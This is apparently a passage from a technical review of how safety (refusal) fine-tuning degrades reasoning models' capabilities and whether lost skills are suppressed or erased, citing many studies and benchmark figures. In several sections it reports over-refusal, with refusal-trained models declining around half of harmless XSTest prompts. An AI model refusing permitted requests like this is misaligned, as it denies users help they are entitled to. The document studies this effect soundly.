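Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model it came from, so it lost more than the reasoning training had added. Training on examples with long reasoning lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests.

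After correction for guessing, the model lost 69% of its score on GPQA's science questions and 47% on MATH500. It also lost two thirds of its AIME score, but that was a drop from only 12 problems to 4, so mathematics was not clearly the most fragile skill.

Jiang and colleagues had reported that training on SafeChain preserves reasoning. They fine-tuned two DeepSeek-R1 models on 40,000 requests, with answers either from GPT-3.5 or from a larger DeepSeek-R1 model that reasoned at length. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last column shows safe answers to StrongREJECT, the set of forbidden requests mentioned above.

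| Training answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.0 | 83.4 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| From GPT-3.5 | 75.7 | 79.4 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| With long reasoning | 79.5 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 53.4 |

The requests were the same, so the difference comes from the answers. Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score by nearly two thirds, while training on the long answers did not lower it.

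This result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, although they present the two as contradictory. The full SafeChain dataset includes harmless requests, which give the model practice in reasoning normally, whereas Huang and colleagues used only harmful ones. The models also differ. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek models on text from a larger DeepSeek model. When Huang and colleagues did much the same with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its GPQA score fell by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO.

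Long reasoning may also have preserved ability partly by changing the models less. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, down from 50.7%. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Refusals in the model's own words

If capabilities degrade because the training text is unfamiliar to the model, they should degrade less when the model writes the same refusals in its own words. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same series. They asked it to rephrase each line of thinking and each refusal in DirectRefusal. They kept the original text when a rephrasing exceeded 5,000 tokens or included comments on the rewriting task. They then ran five passes of full fine-tuning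 on either the original or the rephrased data.

| Test | Before | After original refusals | Share lost above chance | After rephrased refusals | Share lost above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39.9 | 25.8 | 95% | 37.9 | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.7 | 11.5 | 92% | 20.1 | 46% |
| MATH500 | 81.4 | 10.2 | 87% | 65.6 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 26.6 | 67% | 71.1 | 12% |
| Average | 57.8 | 18.5 | | 48.7 | |

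Rephrasing recovered 30 of the 39 points lost. The model still gave safe answers to 96.3% of harmful requests on average, compared with 99.5% after training on the original refusals and 38.3% before training.

Brevity alone can't explain the difference, because the rephrased thinking is still one line in the example that Xie and colleagues print: "For safety, I must not answer this question." Rephrasing probably also made the data more varied, since it replaced one fixed sentence with many versions. A model that sees the same sentence 5,000 times over five passes may learn to produce it whatever the prompt. Training on 1,000 varied refusals from another model would help separate the effect of variety from that of familiarity.

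Rephrasing helped less with STAR-1, a dataset whose refusals follow several paragraphs of reasoning. The model's average fell to 40.7% after training on the original version and to 44.1% after training on the rephrased one. Even the best of the three rephrased datasets that Xie and colleagues tried left the model 9 points below its starting average, so familiar wording doesn't prevent all of the loss from full fine-tuning.

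#### Does the loss track distribution shift?

Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, as Shi and colleagues did for losses after tone training. To test this explanation, Xie's team compared each fine-tuned model's answers to MATH500 problems with the original model's, using four measures of similarity in wording or meaning.

They first increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600. The answers became less like the original model's, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then held the number at 600 and increased the share of rephrased examples from zero to 100%. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. (The two tests give different accuracies for 600 original examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

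The second test is good evidence that rephrasing helps, because the number of examples stayed the same. The link between similarity and accuracy is weaker evidence about the cause. Similarity and accuracy were both measured after training, and a model that stops showing its working will score lower on both. A stronger test would measure how unlikely the training text was under the original model, then check whether that predicted the loss in accuracy.

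#### Ten examples

Refusal training needs very little data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three datasets, and its average share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. They conclude that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that training mainly activated this ability. If so, most of a 1,000-example dataset adds little safety, while each repetition of its format can further degrade general capabilities.

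The models trained on ten examples refused too often, however. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original model answered every prompt. It answered 51.8% after training on ten DirectRefusal examples and 49.8% after 1,000. Using less data can therefore limit the damage to reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse.

### How much of the loss comes from the test?

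The starting score on MMLU-Pro is suspiciously low, so the result may not reflect as severe a loss of knowledge as it suggests. Before any refusal training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the 57.4% of the Qwen chat model it came from. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thinking and the answer together. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it chooses an option, so truncation probably explains much of the low starting score.

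Truncation is a poor explanation for the further fall to 11.5%. A model trained to reason in one line should finish well within the limit, so its score should have risen toward 57.4%. If truncation hid some of the original model's knowledge, the true loss could be larger than the table shows.

Missing or unreadable answers are a better explanation. Two of the six fine-tuned models scored 4.3% and 7.6%, below the guessing rate of about 10%, so they probably gave no readable option for many questions. The model that scored 4.3% was trained on R1-ACT, in which 859 of the 959 examples end after the thinking and leave the answer blank. A model could easily learn from these examples to leave its answers to science questions blank too.

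The model may have lost some of the points by refusing to solve harmless mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues attribute the low similarity of its MATH500 answers to its tendency to repeat the refusal line from its training data.

The mathematics scores raise similar doubts. Xie and colleagues report 60.4% on GSM8K for the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, but Shi and colleagues measured 87% for the same model. The two groups that trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal used the same learning rate and number of passes. Both found that the GPQA score fell to about 35%, but the MATH500 score fell to 48.8% in one experiment and 74.4% in the other.

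Coding scores can vary even more. Jiang and colleagues measured 39.0% on HumanEval for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before safety training, and more than 62% after either kind of safety training. A later study of RL, discussed below, measured 89.6% for the same model before any safety training. Refusal data is unlikely to have taught the model to program, so the 39.0% score probably understates its coding ability by a lot.

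These problems make the exact size of the safety tax uncertain, but they don't account for all of it. GSM8K solutions are short, so truncation is unlikely to explain the fall from 81.0% to 26.6%. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, which should have reduced grading errors caused by unexpected formats. To find out what caused the rest of the fall, researchers would need to sort the failed replies into refusals, missing answers, skipped working and calculation errors.

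### Safety training with rewards

All the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Huang and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning may behave differently. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO after a short round of SFT on 100 prompts. GPT-4o scored each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the thinking identified the harmful intent, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the thinking and answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice.

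The researchers call these rewards verifiable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one that comes from a simple fixed rule rather than a large model. By that definition, only some of the rewards for mathematics and code qualify, and any mistakes GPT-4o makes carry over into the safety scores.

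Each batch also contained mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. The method therefore replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

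For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-2, 3)$, the inner product is $-2$ and the corrected gradient is $(0, 3)$. The correction removes the part of $g_s$ that pointed against $g_r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. It is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only the skills that the reasoning problems in the batch represent.

The table shows average scores on AIME, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. The ordinary GRPO runs used a single reward for whether the response was safe.

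| Model size | Before | Ordinary GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

Even ordinary GRPO lowered scores by less than 4 points on average, far less than SFT on one-line refusals did. With the full method, only the 7-billion-parameter model had a lower average than before. But the average doesn't show that this model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, so the researchers' claim that they effectively eliminated the safety tax is too strong. They also trained a 671-billion-parameter model, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

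These models were trained on reasoning problems as well as harmful requests, which may hide some of the capability loss from refusal training. A control model trained only on the reasoning problems would show how much higher the scores could have been. The gradient correction seems to have contributed little to coding performance. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, 1.2 points lower than with it.

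RL can also damage reasoning without improving safety. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while its rate of unsafe responses barely changed (15.4% before training, 15.2% after).

Evolution strategies worked better. This method adds random noise to copies of the model and moves the weights toward the copies with the highest rewards. The researchers also penalized movement away from the original weights. With only 30 prompts, the method reduced unsafe responses to 9.9% and kept mathematics accuracy at 92.5%, a loss of one problem. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two methods used different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better in general. But the evolution strategies result shows that a model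 can become safer with almost no measured loss in mathematics.

### Refusing, or the form of the examples?

The one-line refusals in DirectRefusal do little damage when training can change the weights only slightly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the dataset to train three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases. The form of the data is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. LoRA had no such advantage with a small chat model that doesn't reason at length, so the benefit may not extend to other models.

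Xie and colleagues combined rephrased refusals with QLoRA and found no average loss in reasoning. The model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests, and its average reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to refuse without becoming worse at reasoning. Their comparison with unrephrased data is uninformative, because that QLoRA run left the model as unsafe as before.

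Other researchers have also reduced the loss of general capabilities by having the model generate its own training text. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, filtered the responses for safety and trained each model on its own refusals. They report large gains in safety with competitive reasoning scores.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even a fixed set of examples written by the model itself is not ideal, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every token equal weight while the decision to refuse or comply depends mostly on the beginning of a response. They compared a small Qwen3 model's next-token probabilities with and without a safety prompt, and found that the differences were largest in the first ten tokens and faded after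 about thirty.

Their method lets the model write a new response at each step and trains it to match the probabilities of a frozen copy that has the safety prompt. The weights barely change where the model and the copy already agree. Across five models, this balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on self-written refusals. *EOPSA* (2026) narrows the training to the tokens most relevant to safety.

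The evidence therefore suggests that the safety tax comes mainly from the form of the examples combined with full fine-tuning. Refusing harmful requests seems to require only a small change to the model, but training on thousands of examples that repeat the same line of thinking, with no harmless examples among them, teaches it much more than refusal.

Refusal training more directly reduces a model's help with harmless requests. A model trained on the full R1-ACT dataset answered 81.2% of the XSTest prompts, while one trained on ten harmful examples alone answered 43.8%. The 100 harmless examples in the full dataset may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to their RL training and cut false refusals from 47.7% to 22.3% on average across three tests, but the original model had refused only 4.7%.

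## Are the lost skills erased or only suppressed?

A fine-tuned model often retains much of what it seems to have lost. The clearest evidence comes from factual questions. One model's accuracy on them fell to about 10%, but after retraining on other questions of the same kind, it rose to 96%. Mathematical ability has also returned after a few training steps, and in-context learning has partly returned without any retraining. In the best test on languages, a very small model could easily recover its second language at first, but after longer training it had to relearn the language almost from the beginning.

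Fine-tuning may suppress a skill, so that the model still has what the skill requires but no longer uses it, or erase the skill, so that the weights no longer support it. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the skill is suppressed | If the skill is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The skill returns for some prompts | The model fails whatever the prompt |
| Retrain for a few steps | The skill returns quickly | Relearning takes about as long as learning did |
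| Examine internal representations | They still carry the information the skill needs | They no longer carry it |

With LoRA, a developer can always restore the original model by removing the added matrices, so the question is whether the model still has the skill while those matrices are in use.

Retraining a model to see whether it still has a skill can also teach it that skill. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) avoids this problem when testing whether a model still knows a concept after an attempt to remove it. It retrains the model on paragraphs about the concept that leave out the answers to the test questions, so a correct answer afterwards suggests that the model had kept the information. This works for facts but not for arithmetic, because practice on other problems teaches the method for solving the test problems. For a skill, researchers need to compare how long the model takes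 to relearn it with how long a model that never had it takes to learn it.

### A wrong guess about the task

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit guess about which task a prompt is asking for. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a similar account. For a list of possible tasks $\theta$, it amounts to

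$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x)\, P(y \mid \theta, x)$$

The first factor is the probability that prompt $x$ calls for task $\theta$, and the second is the probability of answer $y$ if it does. Suppose a model treats word problems as mathematics with probability 0.9 and solves 80% of those it treats that way, so it gets 72% right overall. If fine-tuning cuts the first factor to 0.2, accuracy falls to 16%, although the model is as good at mathematics as before.

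On this account, a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the skill back, because it is less likely to trigger the new task. Kotha and colleagues tested such prompts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the skewed guess inside the model. They represented each task by a function vector, a list of numbers computed from the model's activity on prompts with worked examples. The vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that contributed most to correct answers. They then fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of language tasks, mostly with LoRA.

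Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, raised the fine-tuned models' scores on it by an average of 7.3 points in one set of results. Subtracting the function vector for the most recent training task raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither method changed any weights, so the models must have kept some of the ability. The gains from adding a vector are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result.

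The damage was greater when prompts contained examples. After training on classification tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, but from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. Guessing would score about 25, since each question has four options. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the examples activating the function of a recently trained task instead of the right one.

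Some abilities also came back during further training on other tasks. The same Llama model's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original level after two writing tasks, then rose to 122% after two more.

### Facts that return

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* for a fall in performance that doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

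To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers took copies of the model at different stages of training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in the final copy. The people were invented, so the model couldn't have worked out the answers to the other half from the ones it saw.

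This is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but it doesn't show that recovery is cheap, because half of the old questions is a large retraining set. (Ten examples were enough in a separate test, but that test restored refusals, not facts.)

#### Why the facts disappear together

Palit and colleagues found that facts can return even without retraining on old data. They also used invented biographies, and chose them so that one group of the old people shared no answers with the new people. Recall of that group's facts collapsed early in fine-tuning, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

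They explain the collapse with a small model of memory. Let $h_a$ be the model's internal state when a prompt asks for old fact $a$. Training on $n$ new facts changes that state at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $k_a$ and $k_b$ represent the questions about an old and a new fact, and $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on the new fact. Questions about different people have similar wording, so their representations overlap by about the same amount, $\alpha$. The result depends on the average gradient $\bar\delta$ but not on which old fact the prompt is about. All the old states therefore move together toward the new answers, and the differences between them remain.

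The shift reverses because a normalization layer keeps each state at a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish facts, old and new, from one another. Once the model has learned those details for the new facts, the shift interferes with them and training undoes it. But changes specific to each old fact continue to build up, and these cause the slow decline.

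The pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, recall did not recover by itself. But when the researchers removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

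#### Losses that are harder to reverse

*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) compared 14 base models with versions that had further training and were worse at predicting ordinary web text. To try to reverse the decline, Yang gave every token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the prompt, which recovered less than 10% of the loss. Also adjusting how spread out the probabilities were raised the recovery to at most 36%, but the same correction recovered 29% in a simulation of random damage. Most of the loss is therefore not a uniform shift in the model's output preferences, though it could still be suppression that varies with the prompt.

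Some erasure may also be unavoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on how much it forgets, even when training includes old data to prevent forgetting.

### A language that fades in two stages

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes how a lost ability is first suppressed and then apparently erased. The researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned all its weights on English alone for 100,000 steps and tracked several measures.

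| Measure | What it shows | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated sentences in French | Whether the model still writes French | Fell well before step 100 |
| Prediction loss on French text after French text | Whether it still expects French | Rose quickly |
| Similarity between its representations of a French sentence and the same sentence with its words shuffled | Whether it still registers how the sentence fits together | Rose after about step 100 |
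| Prediction loss on English text after French text | Whether it can still use French as context | Rose much more slowly |

Prediction loss can change quickly. The model quickly became worse at predicting French, but it could still use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed.

The researchers checked this by replacing the French passage with unrelated French sentences. Before about step 100, a relevant French passage helped the model as much as a relevant English one. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage helped almost as little as it helped a model never trained on French.

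For the relearning test, they retrained copies from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on bilingual text. The copy from step 100 returned to the original model's level almost at once. Copies from step 1,000 onward needed almost as much training as a model that had seen only English. Recovery therefore became much harder somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps. At about 33,000 tokens per step, that is only 0.1% to 1% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

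Even the English-only model learned French faster than an untrained one, because some of its knowledge of English also helped with French. Comparing relearning speed only with that of an untrained model would therefore have overstated how much of the lost French remained. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did using English and Turkish instead of English and French.

#### Why there are two stages

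To study why fine-tuned models lose skills, researchers used an artificial grammar whose rules they could delete and track. Fine-tuning on the remaining rules soon stopped the model from using the deleted ones in its output, but its internal representations of them lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

The two changes depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each weight update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction varies at random, many updates cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second.

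The experiments matched both predictions. When the learning rate was cut to a third, suppressing the behavior took about three times as many steps, and the representations took about nine times as many to decay. This suggests that the consistent direction of the training updates suppresses the behavior, while random variation between batches causes the representations to decay gradually. A penalty pulling the weights toward their original values could preserve the representations without slowing suppression.

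The grammar experiments also show that the tests for erasure can mislead:

- A prompt that used deleted rules did not make the model produce them again, even while it could still interpret them.
- Relearning began to take longer before the representations decayed, because the model first had to undo the suppression.
- The simplest rules took longer to relearn than a new model needed to learn them.

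A failed prompt or slow relearning is therefore not enough to prove erasure.

It is unclear how soon erasure would begin in a chat model with billions of parameters. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single style of indentation or text formatting. This is closer to narrow behavioral fine-tuning, but the two stages were similarly distinct in only some cases. Tone and persona datasets are usually small, so training on them may often stop while lost skills are still recoverable. This is an inference, because the number of steps before erasure depends on the model, learning rate and batch size.

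### Mathematics, languages and in-context learning

The evidence of recovery is strongest for mathematics. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested models that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions and then lost much of their reasoning accuracy after further fine-tuning on instructions or bare answers. The relearning test used batches of 32 examples and measured the share of the loss recovered after $k$ updates:

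$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the damaged model's accuracy, $a_k$ is its accuracy after $k$ updates, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a comparison model. The comparison model had trained on each solution only once and still scored about 95% after the same further fine-tuning. A few updates restored the damaged model's reasoning, even when only 1% to 1.5% of the retraining examples were worked word problems. So little practice is unlikely to have retaught the models mathematics, which suggests the skill was only suppressed.

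In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered mathematics and coding skills without changing the fine-tuned weights. They used LoRA to train two base models on narrow tasks, then attached a small network that reads the model's internal states and corrects them just before the output. The table shows percentage scores before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and with the correction.

| Model | Fine-tuning task | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
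|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifying contract clauses | 39.3 → 3.6 → 39.4 | 56.1 → 22.0 → 34.8 | 63.8 → 28.8 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifying voice commands | 39.3 → 0.0 → 35.8 | 56.1 → 1.8 → 36.0 | 63.8 → 0.0 → 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classifying contract clauses | 19.9 → 0.0 → 10.8 | 36.6 → 0.0 → 14.6 | 47.6 → 0.0 → 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classifying voice commands | 19.9 → 0.0 → 9.4 | 36.6 → 12.2 → 20.7 | 47.6 → 1.2 → 16.8 |

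Format specialization may explain many of the zero scores, since a model that has learned to reply with a category label cannot write out a solution. With the correction, Qwen recovered nearly all of its mathematics score but much less of its coding score. Llama recovered only about half of its mathematics score.

The correction network is about 0.13% the size of the main model, so it probably relies on mathematical ability the main model still has. But Tang and colleagues developed the correction method using labeled examples of general tasks, and corrected models beat the originals on several multiple-choice tests, so some of the improvement must be new learning.

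RL can also restore reasoning lost during SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that, on reasoning problems unlike those in the training data, RL recovered up to 99% of the loss in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and up to 85% in an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Recovery was only partial if SFT had gone on too long. A closely related paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), found that RL typically brought performance back to its earlier peak without exceeding it, which fits recovery better than new learning.

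Among these studies, only the one on the small bilingual model directly tests whether a model can relearn a language. In the larger Qwen3-8B, replies in the wrong language look like suppression, since a token in the right language was almost always still among the most probable. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tests ways to prevent a switch to English during RL, but not whether a model can recover afterwards. There is no comparable evidence that a chat model can regain lost comprehension or reasoning in a language such as Bengali.

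The function-vector experiments show partial recovery of in-context learning, but they don't include a relearning test that compares a damaged model with one that never had the ability. Erasure is possible in principle. In the simplified attention model described earlier, fine-tuning could set the parameters that compare examples with a new input to zero, and a better prompt then couldn't restore the ability.

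### What a user can and cannot tell

Someone who sees only a model's wrong answer can't tell whether the skill was suppressed or erased. If the skill was only suppressed, a different prompt may recover it. When a model has stopped showing its working, asking for each step may restore the right answer. A request in a different format may also avoid the habit that fine-tuning created, but neither approach will help if the skill is gone.

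A new prompt that works shows only that the model can solve that problem with that wording, and the next request may trigger the old failure again. Adding examples isn't a safe remedy either, since doing so lowered the Llama 2 model's HellaSwag score after fine-tuning. Even if every prompt fails, the skill may still be there, as it was for the deleted grammar rules.

A developer can investigate further by retraining a copy of the model for a few steps and measuring how quickly the skill returns. If it returns at once, a little more training may be enough to fix the released model. If it doesn't, going back to the original weights and changing the fine-tuning may take less work than teaching the skill again.

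## Why are some skills more fragile than others?

There are four main explanations for why some skills fail before others. The skill may require many steps to all go right, it may depend on a few layers of the model, it may rely on weights that few other skills use, or the model may give the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one. These explanations overlap, and each has experimental support. Most of the evidence comes from models whose weights researchers damaged directly. In the broadest of these experiments, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under almost every kind of damage. When all the tasks had the same answer format, MMLU questions were more fragile than the average task. Researchers don't yet know whether skills fail in the same order under fine-tuning.

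### Errors that add up

If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, the chance of a correct answer is $p^n$. The table shows how this chance changes when $p$ falls from 99% to 97%.

| Steps | Correct at 99% per step | Correct at 97% per step | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 85.9% | 9.2 |
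| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 54.4% | 27.4 |

*LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly on long sequences of steps even when each step is simple. Compounding errors could therefore produce large losses on GSM8K and small ones on MMLU even if fine-tuning harmed every step equally.

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared losses on tests of different lengths after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Across three quantization methods and seven chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the average relative loss was 7.16% on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and 15.18% on MATH, whose problems usually take 15 or more. If a typical solution has five steps on GSM8K and 15 on MATH, simple compounding of the GSM8K loss would give a loss of about 20% on MATH, which is roughly in line with the observed figure.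 But MATH problems also have harder steps, and this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Li and colleagues also located the first faulty step in each failed solution. Errors in calculation, or in choosing and using a method, made up a larger share of the new mistakes than of the original models' mistakes. The first mistake tended to come early and make the later steps wrong too. First mistakes would cluster near the start even if every step were equally likely to fail, so this doesn't show that early steps are weaker.

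Real models don't fit the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a mistake in a model's output makes later mistakes more likely, which should make recovery harder. Models do sometimes recover, though. In an experiment cited in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected 16.7%. Fine-tuning can also change the number of steps. By the formula, a model that writes fewer steps should do better, unless it leaves out necessary ones. Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made reasoning both shorter and less coherent.

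A fairer test of compounding is to ask the same questions with and without written reasoning. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) collects such comparisons in an audit of 20 earlier studies. When Yu Sun and colleagues simulated hardware faults, answers with written reasoning held up better than direct answers, the opposite of what we would expect if errors compounded. Xing and colleagues trained models on low-quality data and tested them on the same science questions both ways. After correction for guessing, Llama 3 8B lost 38% with written reasoning and 26% without it, but Qwen2.5 7B lost only 7% with it and 20% without it. Written reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but it also breaks a hard problem into easier parts.

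### Skills that depend on a few layers

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running representation of the text, so researchers can switch off one layer by setting its weights to zero and leave the others working. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) did this to every layer, one at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and three further-trained versions of each.

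Removing the most important layers cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH problems by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia questions were 10% to 30%. The first few layers are a separate case because the models couldn't write coherent text without some of them. The critical layers for mathematics were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On a problem about reading time, Qwen without layer 23 still set up the right division, 120 ÷ 0.4, but answered 2,400 instead of 300.

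The same layers stayed critical for mathematics after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's outputs. Later training that disrupts one of these layers could therefore greatly reduce a model's mathematical ability. But these three kinds of training left the layers working, so fine-tuning won't necessarily damage them.

The comparison with trivia is also flawed because the mathematics answers were long and the trivia answers short, so compounding errors could explain part of the difference. An overlapping team, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), avoided this problem in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by using sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%. The models had no steps to write, so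 the pruning must have harmed arithmetic itself.

Code may depend on some of the same layers. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen chat model sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. It harmed one-sentence summaries of news articles much less.

Retraining repaired only part of the damage. Training on answers from the intact models raised average accuracy on the short sums to 51.1%. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all of a pruned Qwen model's weights on solutions to problems like those in GSM8K, which raised its GSM8K score from 2.1% to 65.2%, still far below the original 89.4%. But a few updates have restored mathematical ability after fine-tuning, so the damage from removing layers is probably more lasting.

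Correcting for guessing also weakens the claim that arithmetic is unusually fragile. The answers to the short sums were single digits, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. On these sums, the pruned models had lost 70% of their above-chance score before retraining and 34% after it. Wang and Bagci calculate that above-chance scores on the multiple-choice tests in the same study fell by 24% to 41%.

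### Directions that few inputs use

A skill can also be fragile because it relies on a narrow part of the weights within a layer. Researchers study this through loss curvature, which measures how quickly a model's prediction loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. For a small step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $v$,

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, v^\top H v$$

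where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The formula leaves out the first-order term, which is close to zero for average text because training has already reduced the loss about as far as small steps can.

A direction in weight space has high average curvature if many different inputs depend on it, and low average curvature if only a few do, even if those few depend on it heavily. Changing the weights in such a low-curvature direction barely affects the loss on ordinary text but can ruin the few tasks that use it.

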